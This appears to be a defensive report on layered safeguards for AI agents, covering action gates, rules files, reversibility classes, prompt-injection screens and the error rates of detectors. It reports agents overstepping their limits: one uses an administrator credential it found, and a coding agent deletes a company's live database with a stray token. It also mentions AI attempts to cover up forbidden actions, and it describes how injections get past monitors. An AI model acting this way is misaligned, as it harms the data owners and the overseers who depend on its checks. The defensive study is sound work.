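- A document or data file contained a planted instruction to send an access token to another address.
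- A project file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

For the first three, Dhuri put a gate in front of the service, a program with a fixed list of forbidden requests and no model in it. With the gate in place, the agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five runs were OpenCode's, three without the rules file and two with it. In one of them, the agent tried an administrator's credential from a backup file, although the rules file forbade using any credential that the agent had not received for the task. It made seven forbidden requests in all. In its final message, the agent cited the rules file, which required a second person to confirm a destructive action.

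The experiment can't settle whether the rules file made agents less likely to cross a line. An error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those. One hint that the rules file helped comes from OpenCode, though five runs are too few to prove much. Without any file, OpenCode used a stray access token in all five runs. With the rules file, it tried a stray credential once, and the gate blocked it.

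Other studies that Dhuri cites suggest that instructions have a strong but uneven effect. In one, by Xu and Wu, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. In another, ContextCov turned the rules in such files into automatic checks, and compliance was 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. The institute should therefore use a rules file for preferences, such as how to format a table, and put any limit that must hold into a guardrail as well. A guardrail works best for limits that someone can write down in advance, as Dhuri could for the gate.

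### When layers multiply protection

An operator who combines safety training with an action check hopes that each will stop what the other misses. An unauthorized action takes effect only if the model proposes it and the check misses it, so its probability is the chance that the model proposes it multiplied by the chance that the check misses it once proposed. The second figure must come from the unauthorized actions that this model actually proposes, because the miss rate in a general test may be different.

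Suppose a well-trained model proposes an unauthorized action in 1% of the situations that invite one, and OpenAI's Auto-review checks its proposals. Auto-review is a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would take Codex beyond its normal permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test and missed 9.7%.

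- If the errors are independent: 0.01 × 0.097 ≈ 0.001, or one situation in 1,000.
- If the check misses half of what this model proposes: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200.

The 50% is invented, but there is good reason to expect a figure above 9.7%. A well-trained model has stopped proposing obviously bad actions, so the bad actions it still proposes are likely to be hard for the check to catch too. If the agent and the check run on related models, they may have learned the same mistaken assumptions. A misleading email can deceive both if both read it. If neither has a record of who owns a job, both may accept the wrong one.

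The institute can make the check's errors less like the agent's by giving the check information that the agent lacks, such as the owner of each job, or by withholding the agent's explanation of why an action is fine. A fixed rule doesn't share a model's misreadings, although its author may have overlooked the same route as the model's trainers. A check designed around the model's known weaknesses can do better than one whose errors are independent of the model's. If it missed 2% of the harmful actions this model proposes, harm would occur in one situation in 5,000.

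Adding checks also increases false blocks. Two checks that each stop 5% of acceptable actions will together stop almost 10% if their errors are independent. The institute wants independent errors because one check can then catch harm that the other misses, so it has to accept some extra false blocks.

### Could better judgment replace the checks?

Many of these complications would go away if the model's judgment were good enough. Trębacz and colleagues write that developers should aim for agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. Employers don't approve every email an experienced employee sends. Good judgment would apply on every route, without a list of forbidden actions or any added delay.

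In some tests, training already provides much of the protection. Dhuri cites IssueTrojanBench, a set of malicious requests to coding agents, in which almost all refusals came from the models rather than the software around them. In a prompt injection test, trained models without guardrails did almost as well as those with them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

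Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless consider such trust premature. They keep the reviewer separate because training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. In a footnote, they suggested that the future they had in mind might come as soon as late 2026. In December 2026, Lindsey listed attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

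It would also be hard to show that a model's judgment is good enough. For the post with confidential figures, the check was worthwhile unless fewer than about one post in 184,000 was harmful. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the institute would need about 550,000 test posts with no harmful ones, and the tests would have to resemble its real work. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even a rate of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading a model's reasoning may help less than it used to.

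Still, better judgment should make some checks unnecessary. As harmful actions become rarer, checks on repairable actions will stop being worthwhile first, and at the institute, checks on file edits already aren't. Agents will probably need a second check on irreversible actions for a long time, however good their training becomes. Many organizations require a second signature on large payments even from employees they trust, since honest people make mistakes and thieves steal passwords.

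### The layers compared

Content moderation is in the table for comparison. The institute can use the other layers together.

| Layer | What it sees | When it acts | How people change it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Users' posts and complaints about them | Mostly after posting, at upload for known material | The site revises its policy and its filters | It acts after people have seen the post, or judges wording when the harm lies elsewhere |
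| Safety training | Whatever is in the model's prompt | Whenever the model produces a response | The developer retrains the model | The lesson does not carry over to a new situation |
| Prompt or rules file | Nothing, because it is itself part of the prompt | Whenever the model produces a response | Staff edit the text | The model misreads a rule or acts against it |
| Input screen | Mail, pages and files from outside | Before the text reaches the model | The operator changes a rule or the screening model | An injection takes an unfamiliar form |
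| Action check | The proposed tool call, and sometimes the user's request | Before the action's effects are final | The operator changes a rule, the checking model or its information | It lacks a deciding fact, or the agent uses a route without a check |
| Output filter | Text on its way out | Before an outside reader can see it | The operator changes a rule or the filtering model | The text looks harmless but reveals something confidential |

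## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how much of the harm people can repair afterwards. The institute's first practical step is therefore to list what its agent can do and work out what it would take to undo each action. Having an undo command doesn't guarantee that an action can be fully reversed, because the command may not restore everything or may need permissions that the agent's user doesn't have.

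### Three conditions for full restoration

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three conditions that must all hold before anyone can restore things exactly:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, contains the complete earlier state.
2. Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or used the changed state.

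Suppose the agent overwrites a table of results. It can restore the table exactly if Git has the old version and the agent has permission to write to the folder. But if a partner has already copied the wrong table into a grant application, restoring the file won't fix the application. Someone may also have a record of the earlier state but lack permission to restore it. For example, a log may show who used to have access to a folder, but researchers can't restore that access themselves if only the server's administrator can change access rights.

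Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes on this basis. The last column applies the classes to the institute.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | At the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | List the jobs on the server |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then tell the user | Edit a private file whose last version is in Git |
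| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Cancel the researcher's own job, which can run again in two hours |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Cancel another group's job, or change who can open a shared folder |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, because outsiders have the information or the loss is permanent | Never act without a person's authorization | Post to the public site, email an outsider, or delete the only copy of a file |

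An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one. An unclassified tool counts as R4. A message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it later. Notifications that a system sends as a side effect don't raise the class, although Waghmare and Sufi concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance. The institute should be stricter if its notifications quote the changed text.

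The class doesn't measure harm. A typo in a public post is R4 but hardly matters, whereas cancelling a month-long computation may be R2 and still cost thousands of dollars. In the earlier cost comparison, the class gives a rough idea of *r*, the recoverable share, but not of *H* or *p*.

### Undoing and compensating

Refunds, apologies and corrections compensate for a mistake, which means they lead to a state the people involved can accept. They don't undo the mistake, because the customer still went without the money for a week and readers still saw the wrong figure.

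Database researchers worked out this difference long before there were AI agents. Some database operations run for hours or days and can lock other users out in the meantime. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such an operation into a sequence of steps, called a saga, and pairing each step with another action that compensates for it. If a saga books seats on five flights and fails after the third, the system cancels the third booking, then the second, then the first.

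Cancelling a booking should remove only that booking, not restore the old state. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, the saga adds one, and other customers then add three, making 84. Writing the old value of 80 back into the database would wipe out the other customers' three bookings, so the compensating step has to subtract one, leaving 83.

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) define the purpose of compensation as cancelling the effects of one operation while leaving intact the work that others have since built on it. Their example is a customer who returns goods to a store. By then the store may have ordered replacements from its supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether to cancel the order, and whether to give a refund or store credit, depends on the store's policy, so no general undo command could reverse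 the sale correctly.

Some actions are harder to compensate for than others. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested sending a second letter to explain a mistaken one and a stop-payment message for a mistaken check, but noted that there may be no way to take back a missile launch. At the institute, compensation works quite well for a leaked password. Readers won't forget it, but staff can make it useless by changing it within minutes, though somebody may have used it before then. Staff have no similar remedy if a partner's confidential figures leak.

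Sagas also suggest that an agent should leave a step it can't undo until last. The last step of a saga needs no compensating partner, since no later step can fail. An agent that corrects a figure, redraws a chart and announces the change on the website should therefore make the announcement last.

### Classes or a score

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes: idempotent (the paper's term for actions that change nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. It follows from these definitions that no planner, however capable, can fully satisfy a new instruction that conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken.

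Their method keeps the work done before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, and redoes the rest. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks, it produced about as good results as starting over and wasted about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. The compensable class suits an email with the wrong meeting time, while R4 suits one with confidential data. An operator who must choose one class for all outgoing mail should choose R4, since the agent may not recognize which kind it is sending.

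*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before each tool call that would change something, the paper's program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. A person has rated the possible steps in advance. An exact inverse scores *w*, the rater's confidence in that step. So does an inverse that works only under some condition, if that condition currently holds. A compensating step scores *w*(1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee. Using something up irreversibly, or causing an effect outside the system, scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

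For example, if the rater is 95% confident that a booking can be cancelled at a loss of 30%, the score is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and the program refuses to book. A single number is convenient, but it combines confidence and loss, so a score of 0.7 could mean a guaranteed loss of 30% or 70% confidence in an inverse that would lose nothing. Using only the weakest step's score also ignores how losses add up, so ten steps that each lose 15% would pass as easily as one.

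Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. On the airline tasks, the average score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two that had done best without the program. On the retail tasks, it fell for five of the six. Across all three businesses, scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. Some may have fallen because customers often want something irreversible, and a program that simply refuses it also blocks legitimate requests. For the institute, a low score for an action would be a better reason to ask the researcher than to refuse.

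### What the classes change in practice

Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are R4 and only 31 are R1. These figures count each tool once, though an agent may use some tools very often and others never.

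The classes are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, also with AI assistance, and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi approved the AI's proposals in batches for all but the first nine ratings, so this review by one AI-assisted person was not an independent test.

The overall match of about 51% is also misleadingly low, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting the sample to match the full list gives about 74%. Disagreement was greatest in R1, where it matters most because the agent may act without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to higher classes. Among the tools in R0 and R4, more than four in five kept their class. The institute can probably trust its first impression of which actions are harmless and which are irreversible,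 but should recheck anything it considers easy to restore.

To test how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and counted the tool calls for which their program would have requested approval. A prompt injection had achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of them. Their program would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule that requires approval for every write and no reads would have done so in 18.

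The program caught the 11 extra cases because of how it treats web reading. A web request can leak data, so the program raises it to R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the address is on an approved list, which was empty in the replay. When the researchers counted web reading as ordinary reading, the program caught the same 18 cases as the simple rule. The advantage therefore came from watching for leaks, which an operator could add to a read/write rule without sorting actions into five classes.

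Sorting actions into classes also didn't reduce interruptions. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the program would have prompted for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each. Nobody was interrupted during the replay, so it can't show whether people would have approved the right actions or what the agent would have tried after a refusal. But it gives the institute no reason to expect that sorting alone would reduce prompts, and the institute would have to make more actions restorable to do that.

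### When one tool belongs in several classes

A tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments, the details the agent fills in when calling it. Cancelling a job is R2 or R3 depending on whose job it is. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can call a function that changes data. During Sufi's review, the AI assistant recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

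Identical calls can differ in how fully they can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi had classed a Git commit as R1 because one command undoes it. When they committed and then ran that command during a merge, which combines two lines of work, it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

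It is therefore safest to start each tool in the class of its worst possible effect and lower the class only for narrowly described calls. At the institute, a cancellation could count as R2 if the scheduler lists the researcher as the job's owner and the input files still exist, and as R3 or R4 in every other case. A rule that looks only for dangerous words would let through anything its author had not thought of.

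Tool makers supply some of this information. Under MCP, a server can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems. The standard calls these marks hints and warns against relying on them unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi used the hints to sort 481 tools into classes, and 118 of the tools ended up in a different class than in their own list. For 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped an approval that their list required, and for 41 it would have added one that the list did not require. MCP has no hint for marking an action that can be compensated for.

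Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes a sensible way to use the hints in a personal assistant. The assistant treats a tool as a write unless its maker has explicitly marked it as read-only, and every write waits for Lambert's approval. A missing mark can therefore cause an unnecessary prompt but not an unapproved change. A tool wrongly marked as read-only could still make changes without approval, but Lambert runs the tool server and can correct the marks. On the public servers, the hints marked as read-only ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi had put in R4.

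### Restoring a file can erase later work

An edit that is easy to undo right away can become harder to undo as others build on it. Suppose the agent puts a wrong figure in a report on Monday, and a colleague adds two pages on Tuesday. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit removes the wrong figure, but it also removes the colleague's two pages.

Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit in four test files:

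- Restoring the whole file brought back the original text but erased the colleague's later edit every time.
- Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since protected the later edit, but left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix.
- A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

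The same thing happened in a database. The agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, so deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its starting state, and a test that checked only for that match would have counted the recovery as a success. When the institute tests its own undo procedure, it should have a second person change something before the undo runs and check whether that change survives.

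### Backups within the agent's reach

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the live data, and the backups attached to it disappeared too. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

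Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account of the deletion. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account. It sent the deletion directly to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give commands, and the API carried it out immediately. Someone deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on April 13. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

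PocketOS had backups, but Information Age reports that the latest ones were in the same volume, which Crane had not known. The newest backup the company could still use was three months old. PocketOS recovered its recent data only because Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. According to Leib, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The deletion was therefore R3 at best for PocketOS, since nobody at the company could reverse it or knew whether Railway could.

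Lambert argues that holding every write for approval would have stopped this deletion. That is true only if the rule also covered shell commands, because the agent used curl, a general program for sending web requests, rather than a tool named "delete volume". A rule based only on the labels of specialized tools would not have applied.

The institute should keep at least one backup that the agent can't delete with any credential it might find, including those left on staff computers. Staff can test this by creating a dummy backup and trying to delete it with the agent's account and with each token on the machine where the agent runs. They should also check the provider's documentation for caveats. Railway's *Backups* page includes one that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

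### Making an action recoverable before it runs

Zhai and colleagues point out that better planning can't reduce the harm from actions an agent has already taken. Operators can reduce it only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. Both often take fewer resources than checking every action, and they also help when a check misses something.

The harness can save the current state before it lets the agent change anything. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) includes this practice among four principles for building safe agents. The real action can then go ahead at once, without a trial run in a disposable copy. Waghmare and Sufi allow an operator to treat an action as R1 on this basis if the operator specifies what the harness saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The harness must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. If it can't, the action keeps its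 original class.

For a database, the copy can be a single value. Suppose the agent changes a project's budget from 500 to 800 dollars. The harness records the 500, and the undo command sets the budget back to 500 only if it is still 800. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of undo restored the value and kept later changes to other rows, but did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

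Saved copies alone won't remove many approval prompts. In the replay, 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a copy. In a simulation, restoring the copies undid all 15 exactly, but 14 came from runs under attack, so copies would have removed only one approval prompt from ordinary runs. Restoring a copy also can't reverse a payment or a disclosure.

Soft deletion means that a delete command only hides the data, and the system erases it later. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, a volume that an agent deletes on Friday evening would be gone by Sunday evening, before anyone returned to work. AISI's staff needed about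 three days to discover what their agents had done. Thirty days would be a safer choice for the institute's shared results, if it can afford the storage. The agent must also be unable to erase the hidden data itself.

For text, the institute can let the agent write drafts but not send them. Writing a draft is then R1 and only sending is R4, so a person or an output filter has just one step to check. Delayed sending is weaker, because it helps only if someone looks during the delay. With a ten-minute delay, an email written at 3:00 a.m. leaves at 3:10 whether or not anybody has read it. In Lambert's assistant, by contrast, a proposed change goes ahead only if Lambert approves it within ten minutes. The institute would want the same approval rule, but with a longer limit for mail written overnight. Some messages will go out late as a result, but for most of the institute's mail this matters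 little.

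## Screening what the agent reads

Reading a file and listing jobs belong to the safest recovery class, but they too have a point of no return, which comes when the harness adds the resulting text to the prompt. The model then receives that text again in every later round, and the text can influence any tool call that follows.

### What remains after reading

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and no technical mechanism forces it to obey only the user. Recent models usually ignore commands in a stranger's email, but an attacker can word a command so that it seems to be part of the task.

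Suppose the institute's agent reads such an email at nine o'clock and somebody notices at ten. Ending the session discards the prompt, but the agent may already have copied a false claim into a report or saved a note for later sessions.

Saved notes are the harder problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required. The counts are estimates, though the survey searched specifically for work on rollback.

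Deleting a bad memory may not be enough either. If the agent summarizes its notes on Friday and a researcher deletes one on Monday, the summary may still contain the deleted claim. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering the current prompt can't repair this, because the harmful content is already stored. The institute should therefore screen text again before the agent saves it, and store the source and date with each entry so that staff can find everything that came from one bad email.

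Finding poisoned memories later is difficult. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every harmless session in which an agent consulted its memory before sending an email, which agents with a memory do routinely.

### Where the text comes from

| Input | Who may have written it | What a screen can look for |
|---|---|---|
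| User's request | The user, or a stranger whose text the user pasted | Requests outside the agent's job |
| Web page | Anyone | Instructions to the agent, including text that visitors can't see |
| File | Colleagues, partners or the makers of a downloaded program | Instructions that have nothing to do with the file's purpose |
| Tool result | Whoever entered the data | Instructions in fields meant for names, dates or numbers |
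| Message from another agent | The other agent, influenced by whatever it read | Requests that go beyond the shared task |

Tool results are easy to overlook as a source of untrusted text. The institute's job list comes from its own scheduler, but other groups name their own jobs, so a stranger can put text into the list. Kim and colleagues add that attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the harness puts into the prompt before the agent reads anything else.

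Messages between agents may need a different check, because a harmful request can look like ordinary delegation. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a task about one student's quiz grew into a request for all students' records. The checks inside the individual agent let the request through, but a second check blocked it after comparing the message with a written description of the agents' roles.

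### Four ways to respond

- Block. The harness withholds the whole text. This gives the strongest protection, but a false alarm can make the task impossible.
- Remove the suspect part. The agent still gets the rest. This works well if a fixed rule can find the part, such as invisible text on a web page, and badly if the injection is mixed into sentences the agent needs.
- Warn. The agent gets the full text with a caution. A false alarm costs little, but the model still reads the injection and may follow it.
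- Pass it on as data only. The simplest way is to put markers around the text and tell the model to treat it as information. A stricter way is to keep the text from the model that plans.

Markers add little overhead, but their benefit varies a lot. Kachuee and colleagues tested them with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. Markers cut the attackers' success rate from 34.5% to 0.7% for planted puzzles meant to waste the model's reasoning, but only from 24.0% to 22.1% for instructions that spread from agent to agent.

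### A screen that warns: the probe in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode includes an input screen that Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe. If the institute's agent fetched a web page, it would work like this:

1. The tool fetches the page and returns its text.
2. Before the text enters the agent's prompt, the probe scans it on Anthropic's servers. It also scans files, command output and the results of outside tools.
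3. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, the text goes to the agent unchanged.
4. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the system adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the content and go by what the user asked for. The agent still receives the page.
5. The agent proposes its next tool call. A separate classifier, which never sees tool results, judges any call that the fixed rules don't already allow.

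An attack therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and then produce an action that the classifier accepts. When a helper agent in Claude Code returns its work, the classifier also reviews everything the helper did. If something looks wrong, the main agent gets the work with a warning attached.

Warning the agent instead of blocking the result makes sense if false alarms are common. Suppose a screen flags 1% of harmless results and a task involves reading 20 of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Blocking could therefore cause almost one task in five to fail, whereas a warning would let the agent continue. A screen might also flag the examples in an article on prompt injection, even though a researcher who asks for a summary wants the agent to read them.

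A warning helps only if the model acts on it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested whether models that can detect an injection also resist it. On 19.7% of pages, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the injection in one test but followed it in another, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. This shows that recognizing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, but it doesn't measure how well warnings work, because the models didn't get one while doing the task.

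### How often detectors are wrong

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode, including the 17% miss rate, apply to the action classifier, not the probe. Tests of other detectors give some idea of what to expect from an input screen.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the tool results of two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office work, banking, travel and Slack) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows four of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal settings. The last three give the share of injections caught when the detector is set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

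| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which would stop three out of five harmless AgentDojo tasks. One of its false alarms was a message that only reported a password update. PIGuard's developers had trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA texts, though not on the attacks in Liu's main test. They had also trained it on most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught those sentences no more often than unfamiliar ones (52% and 56%). A detector seems to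 need training on texts like those it will screen.

Liu used fixed attacks from public collections, so an attacker who targets a particular detector would probably evade it more often. False alarms don't depend on the attacker, and detectors with many false alarms in one environment usually had many in the other. The institute can easily measure false alarms by running a detector on a few hundred of its own harmless emails, job lists and web pages.

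Some screens are linear probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model already computes as it processes text. They add little delay but require access to the model's internals. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that the usual test for such probes is too easy. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

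In harder tests, a typical probe trained in the usual way flagged 80% of conversations from which the researchers had removed the injection. It also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such harmless cases to the training data and changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. With a stricter threshold, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the old one. In applications not in the training data, the new probe caught 82% and the old one 80%.

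False alarms cost money even if the probe blocks nothing, because many systems send whatever it flags to a slower model. Kale and Vishwanath assume that each follow-up check takes one second and that one result in a hundred contains an attack. At the default threshold, the old probe would lead to 88 hours of follow-up checks per million results, and the new one would lead to 21 hours.

Larger models make similar mistakes. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 19% to 28% of harmless web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its overall detection score was slightly lower. In email, detectors often mistake text about security or instructions for an attack, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). At the institute, a routine reminder to change passwords could easily cause a false alarm.

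### Listing what the agent is for

A screen can compare each request with a list of things the agent is supposed to do, instead of looking for signs of an attack. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber. A language model reads the list and the user's request, and answers with a single token, allow or block. It checks the agent's final reply in the same way.

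The researchers compared several versions on about 2,000 messages. With only a general description of the agent, the model caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a hotel. With a list of allowed functions, refined once after studying the errors, it caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of out-of-scope requests, while false blocks stayed at about 3.6%. With only a list of forbidden requests, it caught 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, because no such list can cover everything outside an agent's job. Using both lists reduced misses further but more than doubled false blocks, to 8.2%.

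The check is also fast. In load tests, half of the checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and 90% within about 61, excluding network delays. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production. But when the researchers tried the same model on queries for one of Uber's own agents, it missed 15% of generic attacks, so the production rates may not hold for the institute's agent.

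An allow list suits a public chatbot, where the person typing may be the attacker. It would be less useful to the institute, whose users are its own staff. Pal and colleagues did not design their system to check tool results. It would therefore miss an injection in a partner's email unless the final reply revealed it, and by then the agent might already have sent the files.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

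CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models connected by an ordinary program. It doesn't depend on recognizing an injection. A researcher using it might write, "Find the meeting date in the partner's email and send it to Maria."

1. The first model sees only this request. It writes a plan as a short program: open the email, extract the date, send it to Maria.
2. The second model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the date.
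3. The connecting program stores the value with labels that record where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against fixed rules and refuses calls that break them.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the institute's files, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote it is never given the email. The attacker can still make the second model return a false date. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models doesn't by itself protect the data passed to a correctly chosen tool call. If the plan took Maria's address from the email, for example, an attacker could substitute another one. The labels are meant to catch this, provided someone has written a rule for it.

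According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo with little change in the number of tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents and describes a remaining weakness. Outside text can affect which planned steps the agents take, but can't add new ones. For example, if the plan says to cancel the meeting room when a partner cancels the meeting, a false email can trigger the room's cancellation.

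This separation makes the agent less flexible, because a model that isn't allowed to read an email can't plan how to "do whatever the partner asks for in this email". Kachuee and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra to test FIDES, another design that keeps untrusted data from the planner. FIDES cut the success rate of attacks that spread between agents from 24.0% to 1.2%. In a test that also included attacks through the user's prompt and the agent's memory, it cut the rate only from 44.6% to 39.3%. Across all six benchmarks, the agent's performance on harmless tasks fell below the level the researchers considered acceptable. For the institute, this kind of separation would suit routine jobs with known steps, such as copying dates from emails into a calendar.

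### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios on Claude Code and Codex, ten times each. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or fraud.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
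|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude figures are almost no evidence of how well the guardrail works. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and a poor guardrail could have produced the same zero. The models' training mainly explains why so few attempts succeeded.

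The Codex figures are more informative, since successes fell by about two thirds, from 137 to 42. But Codex's guardrail, Auto-review, checks actions, and Claude Code's auto mode combines the probe with an action classifier, so the test can't show how much an input screen contributes.

Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the test repeated each scenario ten times, and those repeats are not really independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Even that limit applies only to similar attacks. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so nobody had adapted them to the models in the test or to their guardrails. The test also left out the protections in both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

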